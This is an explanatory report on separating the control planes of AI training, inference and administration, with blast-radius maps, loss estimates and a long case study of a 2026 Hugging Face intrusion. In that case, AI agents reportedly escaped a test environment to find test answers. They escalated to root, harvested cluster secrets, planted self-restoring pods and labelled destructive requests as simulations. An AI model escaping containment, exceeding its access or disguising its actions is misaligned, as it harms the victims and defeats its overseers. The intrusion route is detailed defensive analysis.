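# Separating the control planes of AI training, inference and administration

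## Control planes, blast radius and the three parts of an AI system

An AI system in daily use has three parts. In the training environment, staff build, fine-tune and evaluate models, using data stores, a changing set of tools, and clusters (groups of machines that one piece of software manages as a unit). In the inference environment, servers run the trained models on live requests. The administrative infrastructure contains the systems staff use to run everything else: login and identity systems, consoles, deployment tools, monitoring, and remote control of the hardware.

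Each part has a control plane, the software and interfaces that control what runs where and with which settings and permissions. Separating the control planes means arranging them so that a break-in or mistake in one part does not compromise control of the others. It is easier for a team to buy one cluster, set up one login system and one deployment tool, and let training and inference develop together on them. This saves money and keeps expensive hardware busy, but a single stolen password or bad configuration file can then disable or corrupt the whole system.

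A fictional electricity network operator has 100 accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors) that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models. It uses them for three models, which it retrains every week on new data. One forecasts demand, so that staff can line up enough generation. Another reads measurements from lines and transformers and flags likely faults. The third is a language model that control room staff ask about procedures, past incidents and the condition of equipment. All three models only advise. People make the decisions, and the switching is done by operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical processes. Industrial engineers keep OT apart from office systems by a scheme of network levels. At first, all 100 accelerators sit in one cluster under Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program for spreading software over many machines.

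### One question to the assistant

*Control planes and data planes*, in the AWS documentation, traces both terms to network routers. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. In a cluster, the data plane consists of the machines and processes that do the work, such as answering requests or computing training steps. Network engineers often distinguish a third plane. *What is a control plane?*, by Flinders and Smalley, lists a management plane for configuration and policy. Separating management from control is of little use in an AI cluster, because the same software tends to make both kinds of decision, so "control plane" can cover both.

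Suppose an engineer in the control room asks the assistant which transformers on the eastern line had repairs last month. The assistant replies within seconds, but most of what made the reply possible happened earlier, when someone deployed the model server.

Deployment starts with a written description of which model to serve, where its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are stored, and how many copies to run. A controller in KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, turns this description into lower-level Kubernetes objects. According to KServe's *Control Plane*, the same controller sets up scaling, rolls out new versions and rolls back bad ones. The Kubernetes scheduler then picks a machine with room for the server, and the kubelet, an agent on that machine, starts the server in a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. Kubernetes'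 *Cluster Architecture* places the scheduler in the control plane, along with the API server, which every such instruction passes through.

The model server also needs a workload identity, a credential with which a program proves its identity. The API server issues a signed token, and the kubelet places it in the pod as a file. In an example from Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the token lasts two hours. The kubelet requests a new one once 80 percent of the lifetime has passed, which here is after 96 minutes, and the old token stops working if someone deletes the pod. By default, every pod also receives a token for the API server itself, though an administrator can turn this off. The assistant's model server, which is part of the data plane, therefore ordinarily holds a credential for the control plane, and the access rules determine what that credential permits.

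The engineer's question then reaches a gateway, which applies rate limits and chooses a copy of the model server. That copy generates the reply piece by piece. KServe's *Data Plane* describes this path, which doesn't involve the scheduler or the controller. If the API server crashed at that moment, the assistant would normally keep answering. AWS's *Static stability* attributes this to the data plane keeping the state it already has.

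An intruder who takes over the control plane can swap the model, redirect the questions or delete the server within minutes, using commands the system is designed to carry out. Control planes are also more likely than data planes to fail without an attack. AWS describes its control planes as complicated systems of workflows, business logic and databases, and its data planes as intentionally simpler, with fewer moving parts.

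Some components don't fit neatly into this division. Every Kubernetes cluster should have its own name server, which translates the names of services into network addresses. Containers use it automatically. The name server doesn't schedule anything or answer the engineer, but if it is down, the assistant may be unable to look up repair records in a database. A service that two supposedly separate environments both need in this way is a shared dependency.

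### Blast radius

The blast radius of a component is everything that breaks if it fails, or that an intruder who controls it can damage, read or stop. The term applies to both accidents and attacks. An AWS slide presentation (2025) defines it for accidents as the "maximum impact that might be sustained" in a system failure or faulty change. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares this way of limiting the blast radius to a ship's bulkheads, which confine the water from a breached hull to one compartment.

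A fault spreads along dependencies, so whatever needed the broken component stops or misbehaves. An intruder can also follow permissions, and chooses which route to take. The same component can therefore have one blast radius when it fails and a quite different one when someone breaks into it. If the electricity operator's log server fails, nobody in the control room notices for a while. If an intruder gets into it, they may be able to read every question that staff have put to the assistant, along with any passwords that programs wrote to the logs by mistake. The cluster's name server is nearly the opposite, because it holds few secrets but its failure can stop a great deal.

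The damage itself comes in three kinds, which security engineers discuss as losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Someone may read secrets, including weights, training data, credentials and the text of requests. Although the company can replace a stolen password, it cannot get a copied model back from whoever took it.

Attacks or accidents can alter models or settings. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists data poisoning and sabotage by insiders among the threats, but several of its examples need no attacker. Staff can deploy an unapproved model by accident, and a defective chip can return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Alteration is often the hardest damage to notice, because the output can still look normal, as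 when a demand forecast runs three percent low on cold evenings.

An attacker can also stop the service by sending inputs that demand enormous computation, cutting off the streaming data a model depends on, or attacking the power and cooling. A bad driver update can have the same effect. People at least notice an outage quickly.

Estimating the three kinds separately is useful because a measure against one can make another worse. A second copy of the weights at another site keeps the assistant available after a fire, but also gives a thief another place to steal them from. Shutting down a suspect server protects its secrets but stops the service. How the three kinds rank in severity also depends on the use. For the electricity operator, losing the assistant for an afternoon is a nuisance, and a thief who copies the demand model has probably gained little. A fault detector that someone has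 secretly trained to ignore one substation is dangerous.

### Why the three parts want different things

Training runs a lot of new code on data from outside. Researchers rewrite their programs daily, try new libraries and download models built by strangers. Supercomputer centres have dealt with these habits for decades. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) reports that users there regularly modify and recompile their own software, and mentions one data-mining package with 150 dependencies, each written by someone else. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious dependency named torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training models. Allowing only old, fully vetted software would make a training environment safer, but researchers would soon work around the restriction.

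Inference has to be stable and reachable. Its software should change rarely, and only after testing. But it must accept requests from every user, which for a public service means anyone on the internet. The prompts are untrusted too, since attackers write some to override a model's instructions or extract information from it. Training and inference also use storage differently. Guo and Tomlinson describe training as reading in large batches and often saving checkpoints (snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume), and inference as making many small reads at once. A retraining job that saturates the shared storage can therefore slow down the assistant even when no one has done anything wrong.

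Administrators need access to every part of the system so that they can repair it. The clearest example is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on each server that works independently of the operating system. An administrator can use it to restart an unresponsive machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same, and any malicious code they install in the firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

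Running both environments in one cluster forces one to compromise for the other. If they share one set of accelerator drivers, either the researchers wait for the version they need or the control-room assistant runs on a version released last week. If they share a network, the route training uses to fetch packages from the internet leads to machines that also hold live models. Large training jobs add another risk because, for speed, they let machines read one another's memory directly. Guo and colleagues warn that such traffic may bypass the operating system's kernel and the protections it enforces.

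There is still a real case for sharing, because accelerators are expensive and a company that retrains once a week would leave its training machines idle much of the time if nothing else could use them. Losing some or all of that saving is the main drawback of separation.

### The zones of NIST's draft

NIST's draft Special Publication (SP) 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is the closest thing to an official description of how such a facility is laid out. It bases its layout on SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which divided supercomputers into four zones. The access zone connects the facility to outside networks and checks who may enter. The computing zone runs the calculations, the data storage zone holds the files, and the management zone holds the tools administrators use to configure, schedule and monitor the other zones.

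The draft keeps all four zones and adapts them to AI. The access zone gains an AI gateway that routes inference requests to the right servers, which makes it more exposed than the access zone of a supercomputer. The management zone does more logging, anomaly detection and compliance checks. The computing zone prepares training data, trains models and answers inference requests.

That last point matters most to anyone who wants to separate training from inference, because the zones sort equipment by function and both activities calculate. For the electricity operator the sorting comes out like this:

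| Zone | On the training side | On the inference side |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers' login machines, data transfer servers | The gateway that takes the assistant's questions |
| Computing | The weekly retraining jobs | The servers for the three models |
| Data storage | Past measurements, checkpoints | Finished weights, documents the assistant searches |
| Management | Scheduler, identity system, monitoring, access to BMCs | The same tools |

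A company could follow the zones faithfully and still use one scheduler to run experimental code beside the live fault detector. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to check permissions, versions and approvals before a model goes into production. They recommend zero trust, the principle that a request shouldn't be accepted just because it comes from inside the network, and they mention that physically disconnected systems are sometimes necessary to protect training data. None of these measures separates the machines that train models from the machines that serve them. The omission mostly follows from the draft's purpose, which is to compare AI data centres with supercomputers and find gaps in the security guidance. The draft also leaves out the buildings, the staff, and the OT for power and cooling, which NIST assigns to a related project.

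NIST published the draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. No later version had appeared by early December. A successor may carry a different title, because an executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. It is therefore safer to search by number. Two related NIST publications on supercomputing are already final. SP 800-223 was finalized in February 2024, and a companion set of security controls, SP 800-234, followed in May 2026 as *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Private companies don't have to follow the draft, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), that the finished version could be incorporated into procurement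 rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

A designer can keep the four zones but split the computing zone into one for training and one for inference. Storage then has to be split too. Guo and colleagues point out that most supercomputer file systems leave access control to the machines that mount them, so a rogue machine that mounts one controls all the data in it. Management is harder to divide because it is useful for reaching every system. On some supercomputers, they add, "root" (the all-powerful administrator account) on a single compute node may also give root on every system in all the zones, depending on the configuration. In that configuration, splitting the computing zone does not isolate training from inference, because root on a node in either zone gives control of both.

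## How a break-in spreads when the parts share credentials and clusters

In lateral movement, an intruder moves from the first component they compromise to others. Guo and colleagues warn that some supercomputers have a root account that works on every machine, which makes this trivial. More often an intruder has to gather access piece by piece, and companies seldom publish how this happened. Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets, did so after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, and a much longer technical timeline followed on 27 July. Long extracts from the timeline appear in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The intruder was a set of AI agents running on OpenAI models that had escaped an isolated test environment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident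 and the road ahead* (2026).

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, the earliest at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The intruder spent roughly two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and the rest getting into them. Most of what it tried failed. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 44 percent of the actions on Saturday 11 July, when the intruder went from a single worker to administrator rights over several clusters.

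### From a dataset to the code repositories

Users upload datasets to Hugging Face, and programs called workers open the files and process them. The workers ran in pods in a production Kubernetes cluster. Two flaws gave an uploaded dataset more power than it should have had. One made a worker return files from its own pod as if they were part of the dataset, and the other made it run code that the uploader had written. The file-reading flaw sounds milder, but Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) makes a good case that it deserves more attention. Without running any code, it gave the intruder cloud keys, a permanent database password and the worker's own source code. (Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so it has an interest in this reading.)

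The worker opened strangers' files in a pod that held live credentials, so a file that could control what the worker did could also reach those credentials. A sealed process with no credentials and no network access could have opened the files and passed on only the result. Hugging Face's web address filter rejected every attempt to make the worker fetch from forbidden addresses, but it didn't check reads of local files because those didn't involve a web address.

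The intruder next gained control of the machine running the pod. A machine in a public cloud has its own identity, and the cloud provider's metadata service issues temporary credentials for it. At Hugging Face, pods could reach that service too. The intruder used the machine's identity to get the credentials of a storage driver, which had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. No rule stopped the driver from creating a pod with full access to its host. At 19:53 UTC on the Saturday, the intruder created such a pod and became root on the machine. It then set up similar pods on eleven machines and configured them to return if deleted, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

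Blocking pods from the metadata service would have closed this route, as would an admission policy that makes the API server refuse any pod that asks for control of its host. Narrower permissions for the storage driver would also have helped, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident provides some direct evidence for this. It describes another OpenAI agent that obtained a machine's temporary credentials, which had fairly tight permissions, unlike the driver's. That agent could read details of the machine and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for secrets and broader listings.

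With root access, the intruder could collect credentials in bulk. Between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC it read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. One production object held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traces everything that happened afterwards to the intruder reading it. The object's contents included a key to the company's private network and the credential of an internal connection service. The intruder also found a signing key that let it issue valid identity tokens. Unlike a stolen token, which soon expires, a stolen signing key works until every service stops trusting it.

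Encrypting the stored secrets would have made no difference. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, from trackr.live, explains that such encryption protects against disk theft, but the API server decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it. Splitting the 136 keys among 136 objects would have helped against an intruder with access to only one object, but this intruder could read the cluster's secrets in general, so it would have done little here. The missing boundary was between the cluster and other systems. A cluster that processes strangers' files shouldn't hold keys to those systems.

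Hugging Face's other clusters would have looked separate on a diagram, but staff and programs reached them through the connection service, which used the same credential for all of them, with unlimited administrator rights in each. At 22:43 UTC the intruder used that credential to take control of two clusters within a second. According to Delinea, the intruder went on to reach most of the clusters that accepted the credential. OpenAI reports that the service listed about 54 clusters as destinations. A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the service needed there, would have limited the intruder to one cluster per stolen credential.

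The private-network key gave the intruder a route to the code repositories. It carried a label for build automation, the system that turns source code into running software, so any device registered with the key could reach the internal networks where builds run. The intruder registered devices 181 times, mostly from a machine outside the company. Those registrations would have failed if the network had accepted the key only from Hugging Face's build machines. The intruder also obtained temporary tokens that let it read and write to a small number of internal repositories, and it proposed a code change, apparently to make the build system run it and reveal more credentials. Hugging Face reports that controls on what the build system may execute blocked the attempt. These controls may have prevented the worst outcome of the intrusion, because whatever a build system produces runs with the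 company's approval.

### What it reached and what held

By Hugging Face's account, the only customer content the intruder accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges, stored in five datasets. The intruder also read an internal operational database and some records of searches. The company found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published packages and container images matched the expected versions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is right to call such findings bounded. It gives the example that no unauthorised package shipped, which doesn't mean that the intruder had no write access, and the intruder did have write access to some repositories.

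OpenAI's report on the same events differs from Hugging Face's account in several places. It describes the download of four private code repositories, which is more specific than Hugging Face's description of read and write access. It also says a forged token fetched a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, perhaps part of the five datasets. But Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's timeline, says the forged tokens read only the intruder's own datasets. OpenAI adds that the proposed code change started an automated build job, which sent a test signal over the network. The two accounts are compatible if the controls stopped the harmful change but not the test. OpenAI's summary also describes less access to the clusters than Hugging Face's does, with administrator-equivalent access to one and a privileged pod in another.

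Several boundaries worked, and none of them depended on anyone noticing the attack. The main production database accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and two attempts to enter it failed. The cloud permissions attached to the machines denied every request to change cloud resources. However, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the intruder had marked the destructive requests as simulations. Delinea also counts 84 denied operations against the credential store and cluster keys.

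Hugging Face's monitoring tools linked several weak signals to one attack, but they rated the alert too low and didn't page the staff on call. The attack went from root on one machine to control of two clusters in two hours and 50 minutes on a weekend. Even a prompt alarm at 19:53 would have left responders less than three hours to wake up, understand the attack and cut the right connection. The important actions were also easy to miss. Delinea calculates that the phases that reached the internal systems account for 271 of the 17,600 actions, or about 1.5 percent.

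Hugging Face closed both flaws in its dataset processing, blocked pods from the metadata service and tightened its admission rules. It replaced shared access with narrower permissions, shut down the connection service to rebuild it, and changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Sharing credentials and clusters enlarged the cleanup as well as the break-in. The company had to replace its network keys, cloud keys, database passwords and signing keys too, including those on clusters the intruder had never entered. According to Delinea, when many systems share a long-lived credential, nobody can prove where a thief did not use it. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the training organisation SANS that the team also rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The intruder had left pieces of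 test code everywhere, and responders couldn't tell them from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

### How common the openings are

Breaking into Hugging Face required exploiting flaws in software that reads outside data. Many operators of AI systems leave an easier way in by using software that doesn't require a login. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) traces this to a recurring assumption in AI serving software that the network is trusted and that the operator is responsible for keeping strangers off it.

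Two widely used programs, Ollama and Ray, can be left open to outsiders. Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own hardware, accepts requests only from the same machine by default. The documented setting for serving several users makes it accept requests from every network the machine is connected to. Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over a cluster, has a control dashboard that requires no login by design, and its documentation is written on the assumption that a firewall keeps outsiders away. Attackers exploited Ray's cluster interface in a campaign known as ShadowRay. An open dashboard like Ray's is worse than an open model server because it is part of the control plane.

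To show that these cases are not isolated, Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a measurement of 320,102 language-model services that anyone could reach over the internet, running on 15 different frameworks. In that measurement, many services lacked authentication, and many lacked TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. The services without a login were concentrated on the standard port numbers that scanning programs check first. Hammouchi and Lenzini give no percentages, but they report that an industry scan of about a million AI endpoints had similar results.

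The count of 320,102 includes only services that answer from the internet, so it doesn't show what share of all AI services is exposed, and some of those counted may be hobby projects with nothing valuable behind them. It does show that many operators don't add the protection that the software's makers left to them. A firewall at the edge of the network wouldn't have helped against the intruder at Hugging Face, which was already running code inside. In a shared cluster, a service without a login is open to every pod that can reach it.

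Hammouchi and Lenzini also built a decoy that imitates such services. It replies with prepared answers and never runs anything a visitor sends. In its first deployment, it caught a program for collecting cloud credentials, sent from three different sources. That is a small sample, but the program targeted the same kind of credentials that the intruder used to move onward at Hugging Face.

Vulnerabilities in the software itself are the subject of a study by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*. They collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. Separately, they gathered 597 records of security flaws disclosed since January 2024, which came down to 251 distinct vulnerabilities in 18 projects once they had removed duplicates and irrelevant entries. For 232 of these, the public record explained what triggers the flaw,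 so the researchers could compare them. The patterns that recurred most across projects were these:

| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch an address chosen by an attacker | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe loading of model files, which can run hidden code | 9 | 5 |

Unsafe loading of model files matters most for a training environment, because researchers routinely download other people's models. Dong and colleagues describe a case in LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for fine-tuning models. A user could point it to a model add-on stored elsewhere, and loading the add-on could run an attacker's code. The same weakness existed in ms-swift, a comparable tool with different code. When the team used AI agents to search 20 projects for flaws similar to known ones, they found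 more than 20 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The developers had acknowledged 11 of them by publication.

The number of disclosed flaws depends partly on where researchers have looked, so 251 flaws in 18 projects can't be treated as a rate for the whole field. The sample of projects also leans heavily towards software for coordinating AI agents (373 of the 688), and only 21 are platforms or training tools. Still, a designer should plan for the likelihood that some program in the training environment will one day run an outsider's code.

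Both studies measure how intruders get in, but not what they find afterwards. For example, neither counts the companies that have a service whose one credential opens every cluster. The evidence on what intruders find comes mostly from individual incidents.

### How far one case goes

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a chain like this can succeed against a production AI platform with a security team and working detection. The same intruder met different controls within a few days, which allows a rough comparison between them. Tight permissions on cloud resources stopped the intruder, who got past the loose permissions on the storage driver and the connection service.

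This case can't prove that any single repair would have been enough. Each boundary named above would have closed the route the intruder took, but an intruder that tries thousands of routes may find another. One case also can't show how often such break-ins happen. Few victims publish this much, and few attackers so far have worked for days without a human directing the individual steps. Hugging Face thinks a capable human could have exploited the same flaws.

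The evidence also comes largely from the two companies involved. When noze reviewed the timeline, there was still no independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI later brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The count of 17,600 actions includes only those investigators could recover, mostly from logs on an outside machine the intruder had used as a base.

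The intruder was looking for the answers to a test, so it had no reason to corrupt a model or shut down a service. The limited damage it did is therefore a poor guide to what its credentials would have allowed.

The intruder also started in data processing and moved between the clusters of a hosting platform, so the case bears on training and inference only by analogy. The electricity operator could be broken into in a similar way if its weekly retraining job reads weather files from an outside supplier and a flaw in the program that opens them lets a file run code. The intruder would then be in a pod in the same cluster as the live fault detector. At Hugging Face, the intruder needed a stolen credential for the connection service to reach further clusters. The operator has only one cluster, and administrator rights over it would give the intruder control of all three models.

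## Finding what is shared and estimating the damage

The electricity operator can look for routes like the one through Hugging Face before an intruder does. Its engineers list the components of the AI system and the credentials that give access to them. They draw an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives control of B, then pick a starting point and follow the arrows until they reach nothing new. Everything they reach is that starting point's blast radius.

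A can control B by holding B's password, supplying the software B runs, deciding who can log in as B's administrator, or running underneath B. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* treats anything in control of an object as a security dependency of that object. Its clean source principle requires every such dependency to be at least as trustworthy as the object.

### Drawing the map

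The engineers need to list credentials as well as machines, because credentials create many of the arrows. For each credential, they need to know what it opens, how long it works, and every place that holds a copy. Each of those places gets an arrow to whatever the credential opens.

Permissions to change permissions need arrows too, because an account that can't read the weights but can grant itself the right to read them already has access in practice. *CloudLens* (2024), a method for modelling cloud security, records each permission as a triple of an identity, an action it may take, and the identity or data store it may act on. It uses a separate form for permissions to add new triples.

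Reviewers also have to follow arrows past the first step. *TAC* (2023) describes an incident that exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker used an overly permissive role on a rented server to take on a second role, which could read the stored data. Someone who checked only whether the first role could read the data would have found nothing wrong.

The operator's engineers settle on ten components for their single cluster. The secret store holds passwords and keys, the container registry holds the packaged programs the cluster runs, and the deployment pipeline installs new versions.

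| Component | Control of it gives control of | Components reached, including itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Researchers' accounts, deployment pipeline, cluster control plane | 10 |
| Cluster control plane | Retraining jobs, live model servers, monitoring agents, secret store | 8 |
| Secret store | Model store, container registry, deployment pipeline | 8 |
| Deployment pipeline | Cluster control plane | 8 |
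| Container registry | Retraining jobs, live model servers, monitoring agents | 8 |
| Monitoring agents | Retraining jobs, live model servers, cluster control plane | 8 |
| Researchers' accounts | Retraining jobs | 4 |
| Retraining jobs | Model store | 3 |
| Model store | Live model servers | 2 |
| Live model servers | Nothing else on the list | 1 |

An intruder who can replace programs in the container registry can alter the monitoring agent and wait for the cluster to start it. The agent runs as root on every machine, including those that run the cluster's control plane, so the intruder then controls the cluster. They can also read the secret store, which holds the keys to the model store, the deployment pipeline and the container registry.

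Five of the components reach one another in this way: the cluster control plane, secret store, pipeline, registry and monitoring agents. An intruder who takes any one can take the other four, so protecting four well helps little if the fifth is weak. Microsoft warns that control relationships in most companies build on each other and loop back like this.

All ten components lead to the live model servers, which include the fault detector. A researcher's account reaches these servers in three steps, without anyone breaking into the cluster: the researcher's code changes a retraining job, the job writes new weights to the model store, and the servers load them.

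One loose access rule can greatly change the map. If the rules let the retraining jobs use their API server tokens to create pods anywhere, the map needs an arrow from those jobs to the cluster control plane. The jobs can then reach eight components instead of three, and the researchers' accounts can reach nine instead of four.

A single figure makes whole designs easier to compare. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) uses the average share of the network that an attacker compromises, taken over all possible starting points. If every arrow is certain to work, the operator's map scores 60 percent, and the loose rule raises the score to 70 percent. The average treats all components as equally important and all starting points as equally likely, so it's better for comparing two versions of one map than for judging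 either version on its own.

The map can also show that a planned separation wouldn't work. Suppose the operator moves training to a second cluster but keeps one secret store, registry and pipeline for both. An intruder who controls either cluster can still take over the other. For example, someone who controls the training cluster can read the pipeline's credentials in the secret store and use them to control the inference cluster.

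Some arrows apply only if the intruder finds a flaw. A retraining pod on the same machine as the fault detector can't normally interfere with it, but a bug in the operating system kernel could let it. The engineers can draw such arrows as dashed lines and follow the map twice, with and without them. They also need a second map for outages, where an arrow from A to B means that B stops when A does.

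Electricity companies in North America will soon have to do part of this work. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order from the US energy regulator, approves 11 security standards and new definitions of shared infrastructure and management interfaces. The definitions take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) advises that companies will need to identify, classify and track shared infrastructure alongside their ordinary equipment.

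The wording is useful outside the industry as well. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), the final draft from the body that writes the standards, counts infrastructure as shared if it runs virtual machines for both a grid-critical system and systems with a different impact rating. Storage that both need counts too. Management interfaces include any subsystem that gives console access independently of the server's processor and operating system, so a BMC qualifies. Containers count as software of the machine they run on, so two pods on one machine aren't separate assets. The operator's advisory models may fall outside these rules, whose central category covers systems that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or were misused.

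### Dependencies that people miss

People tend to map the parts they bought for AI and forget the services the company already had. A table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* can serve as a checklist. It lists 15 families of security controls and marks the phases of an AI system's life that need each one. Eleven of them, including identity, logging, supply chain security and network boundaries, appear in all four phases, from design to operation. If a company uses one product per family throughout, each of those products becomes a shared dependency.

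The identity provider is the most important system to check, because it often depends on another identity system. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) traces one such chain from a private GitHub code repository. The repository's users log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, which copies its accounts from an older Active Directory system in the company's offices. Whoever controls the office directory therefore controls the repository, though the repository's administrator may never have considered this. SpecterOps reports that in roughly 95 percent of the companies where it installed its product, the group containing all ordinary users had a path to controlling the whole directory. These companies are the vendor's own customers and may not be typical. Companies without an office directory usually rely on a single cloud identity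 provider, which creates the same kind of dependency.

Two clusters with their own name servers may still depend on the same company server to look up outside names. If that server fails, neither cluster can look up those names. An intruder who controls it can send programs to false addresses, although programs that check certificates will refuse to connect.

As at Hugging Face, the access that keys in secret stores give matters more than the number of stores. If a training secret store contains a key that can be used to change the inference environment, the store belongs on the inference side of the map, whatever its name.

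Deployment pipelines and container registries determine what runs in production, but they are easy to overlook because they seem to belong to software developers. Separate registries still share a source if the company builds the images in both from one base image, since anyone who alters the base image alters everything built on it.

Monitoring agents and device management tools run with high privileges on almost every machine and take instructions from a central server. On 11 March 2026, attackers used such a tool against Stryker, a medical technology company. According to the preliminary account in ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, they took over administrator accounts, created new ones, and used Microsoft's Intune to wipe many devices remotely. Investigators found no malware on the affected systems. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity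 agency, urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. A map needs an arrow from the central server of any such tool to every machine that runs its agent.

A backup of the cluster's database includes the cluster's secrets, and software that can restore a system can also overwrite it. If the operator had forgotten its backup server, adding it as an eleventh component with an arrow to the secret store would give it a reach of nine.

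In a public cloud, one of a company's accounts usually owns the others. In AWS, this is the management account. When a company creates another account under it through the console, AWS adds a role that gives the management account full administrator permissions over the new one. Companies can set restrictions across the whole organisation, but according to AWS, these don't affect users or roles in the management account. Separate accounts for training and inference therefore protect the two from each other, but not from an intruder in the account that owns both.

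### Weighing the damage

Counting components treats a lost log file like a lost fault detector. A weighted estimate multiplies the importance of each component by the probability of damage to it and adds up the results. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, write this as

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

where a is an action on one service, w(s) is the importance of another service s, and p(s | a) is the probability that the action degrades it. The sum covers every service within three steps of the target.

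For a break-in, *a* means "an intruder takes over this component". Suppose the training environment is worth 2 units and the inference environment 20, where a unit is any fixed sum, such as 100,000 euros. An intruder in the retraining jobs is certain to damage the training environment and has, say, a one in four chance of reaching the inference environment. The estimated damage is 2 × 1 + 20 × 0.25, or 7 units.

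Cai and colleagues designed the formula for checking automated repairs, not for break-ins. It is part of GuardedAct, a system that simulates repairs proposed by a language model before letting them run, and sends the riskier ones to a person. To test the system, they injected five kinds of fault into a benchmark social network application and ran 100 trials of each. When the model's repairs ran unchecked, 25.6 percent of previously healthy services got worse, compared with 5.2 percent under GuardedAct. A fixed list of permitted repairs alone brought the figure down to 14.2 percent, so it accounts for part of the gain.

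Two of their choices don't suit a security estimate. They measure importance by traffic, which would rank the operator's secret store and fault detector below its high-traffic assistant. They also stop after three steps, because a pilot study found less than 2 percent of the degradation beyond that point. Slowdowns fade with distance, but a stolen administrator credential works just as well at the fifth step as at the first. On the operator's map, the container registry reaches the deployment pipeline in four steps, so a three-step limit would miss that connection. The formula also depends on a complete map, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

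*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) presents a version for stolen credentials. Its estimate multiplies each component's probability of compromise by the total importance of everything its credentials reach, then adds the results across components. A service that two separate break-ins could reach counts twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low for the given inputs, however the break-ins are related.

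They also show how an attacker can cross a boundary through a shared credential issuer. In their example, payment and order services sit in one domain but accept credentials from a login service in another. Anyone who compromises the login service can also reach the payment and order services, even though the domains look separate.

Taipale and Lainio tested the method on call records from a ticket-booking application with 32 services. Dividing the application into several domains, within a limit on added delay, reduced expected damage by up to 36 percent compared with a single domain. On the same network path, boundaries chosen only to minimise delay reduced expected damage by about 12 percent, so their placement matters a good deal. The 36 percent isn't a forecast for other systems, because the probabilities and importance values were invented and the test assumed that nobody compromises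 the central issuer of any domain. The method also leaves out malicious software packages and any route that doesn't use credentials.

### When separation lowers the average loss

The operator also has to guess the probabilities, but even guesses can show which parts of a design matter. Suppose the yearly chance of an intruder getting in is 10 percent through training, 3 percent through inference and 1 percent through administration. The losses are again 2 units for training and 20 for inference.

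If everything is shared, an intruder who gets in anywhere reaches both environments. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 0.1357. Multiplying this by 22 units gives an expected loss of 2.99 units a year. Adding the three chances instead, as in Taipale and Lainio's upper bound, gives 3.08 units.

Now suppose the operator separates the environments completely and gives each its own administration, with its own 1 percent chance of a break-in. The probability of losing training is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109, and the probability of losing inference is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.0397. The expected loss is 0.109 × 2 + 0.0397 × 20 = 1.01. If both sides still use a common identity provider that someone breaches in 1 percent of years, the loss rises to 1.22.

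| Arrangement | Chance of losing training | Chance of losing inference | Chance of losing both | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 2.99 |
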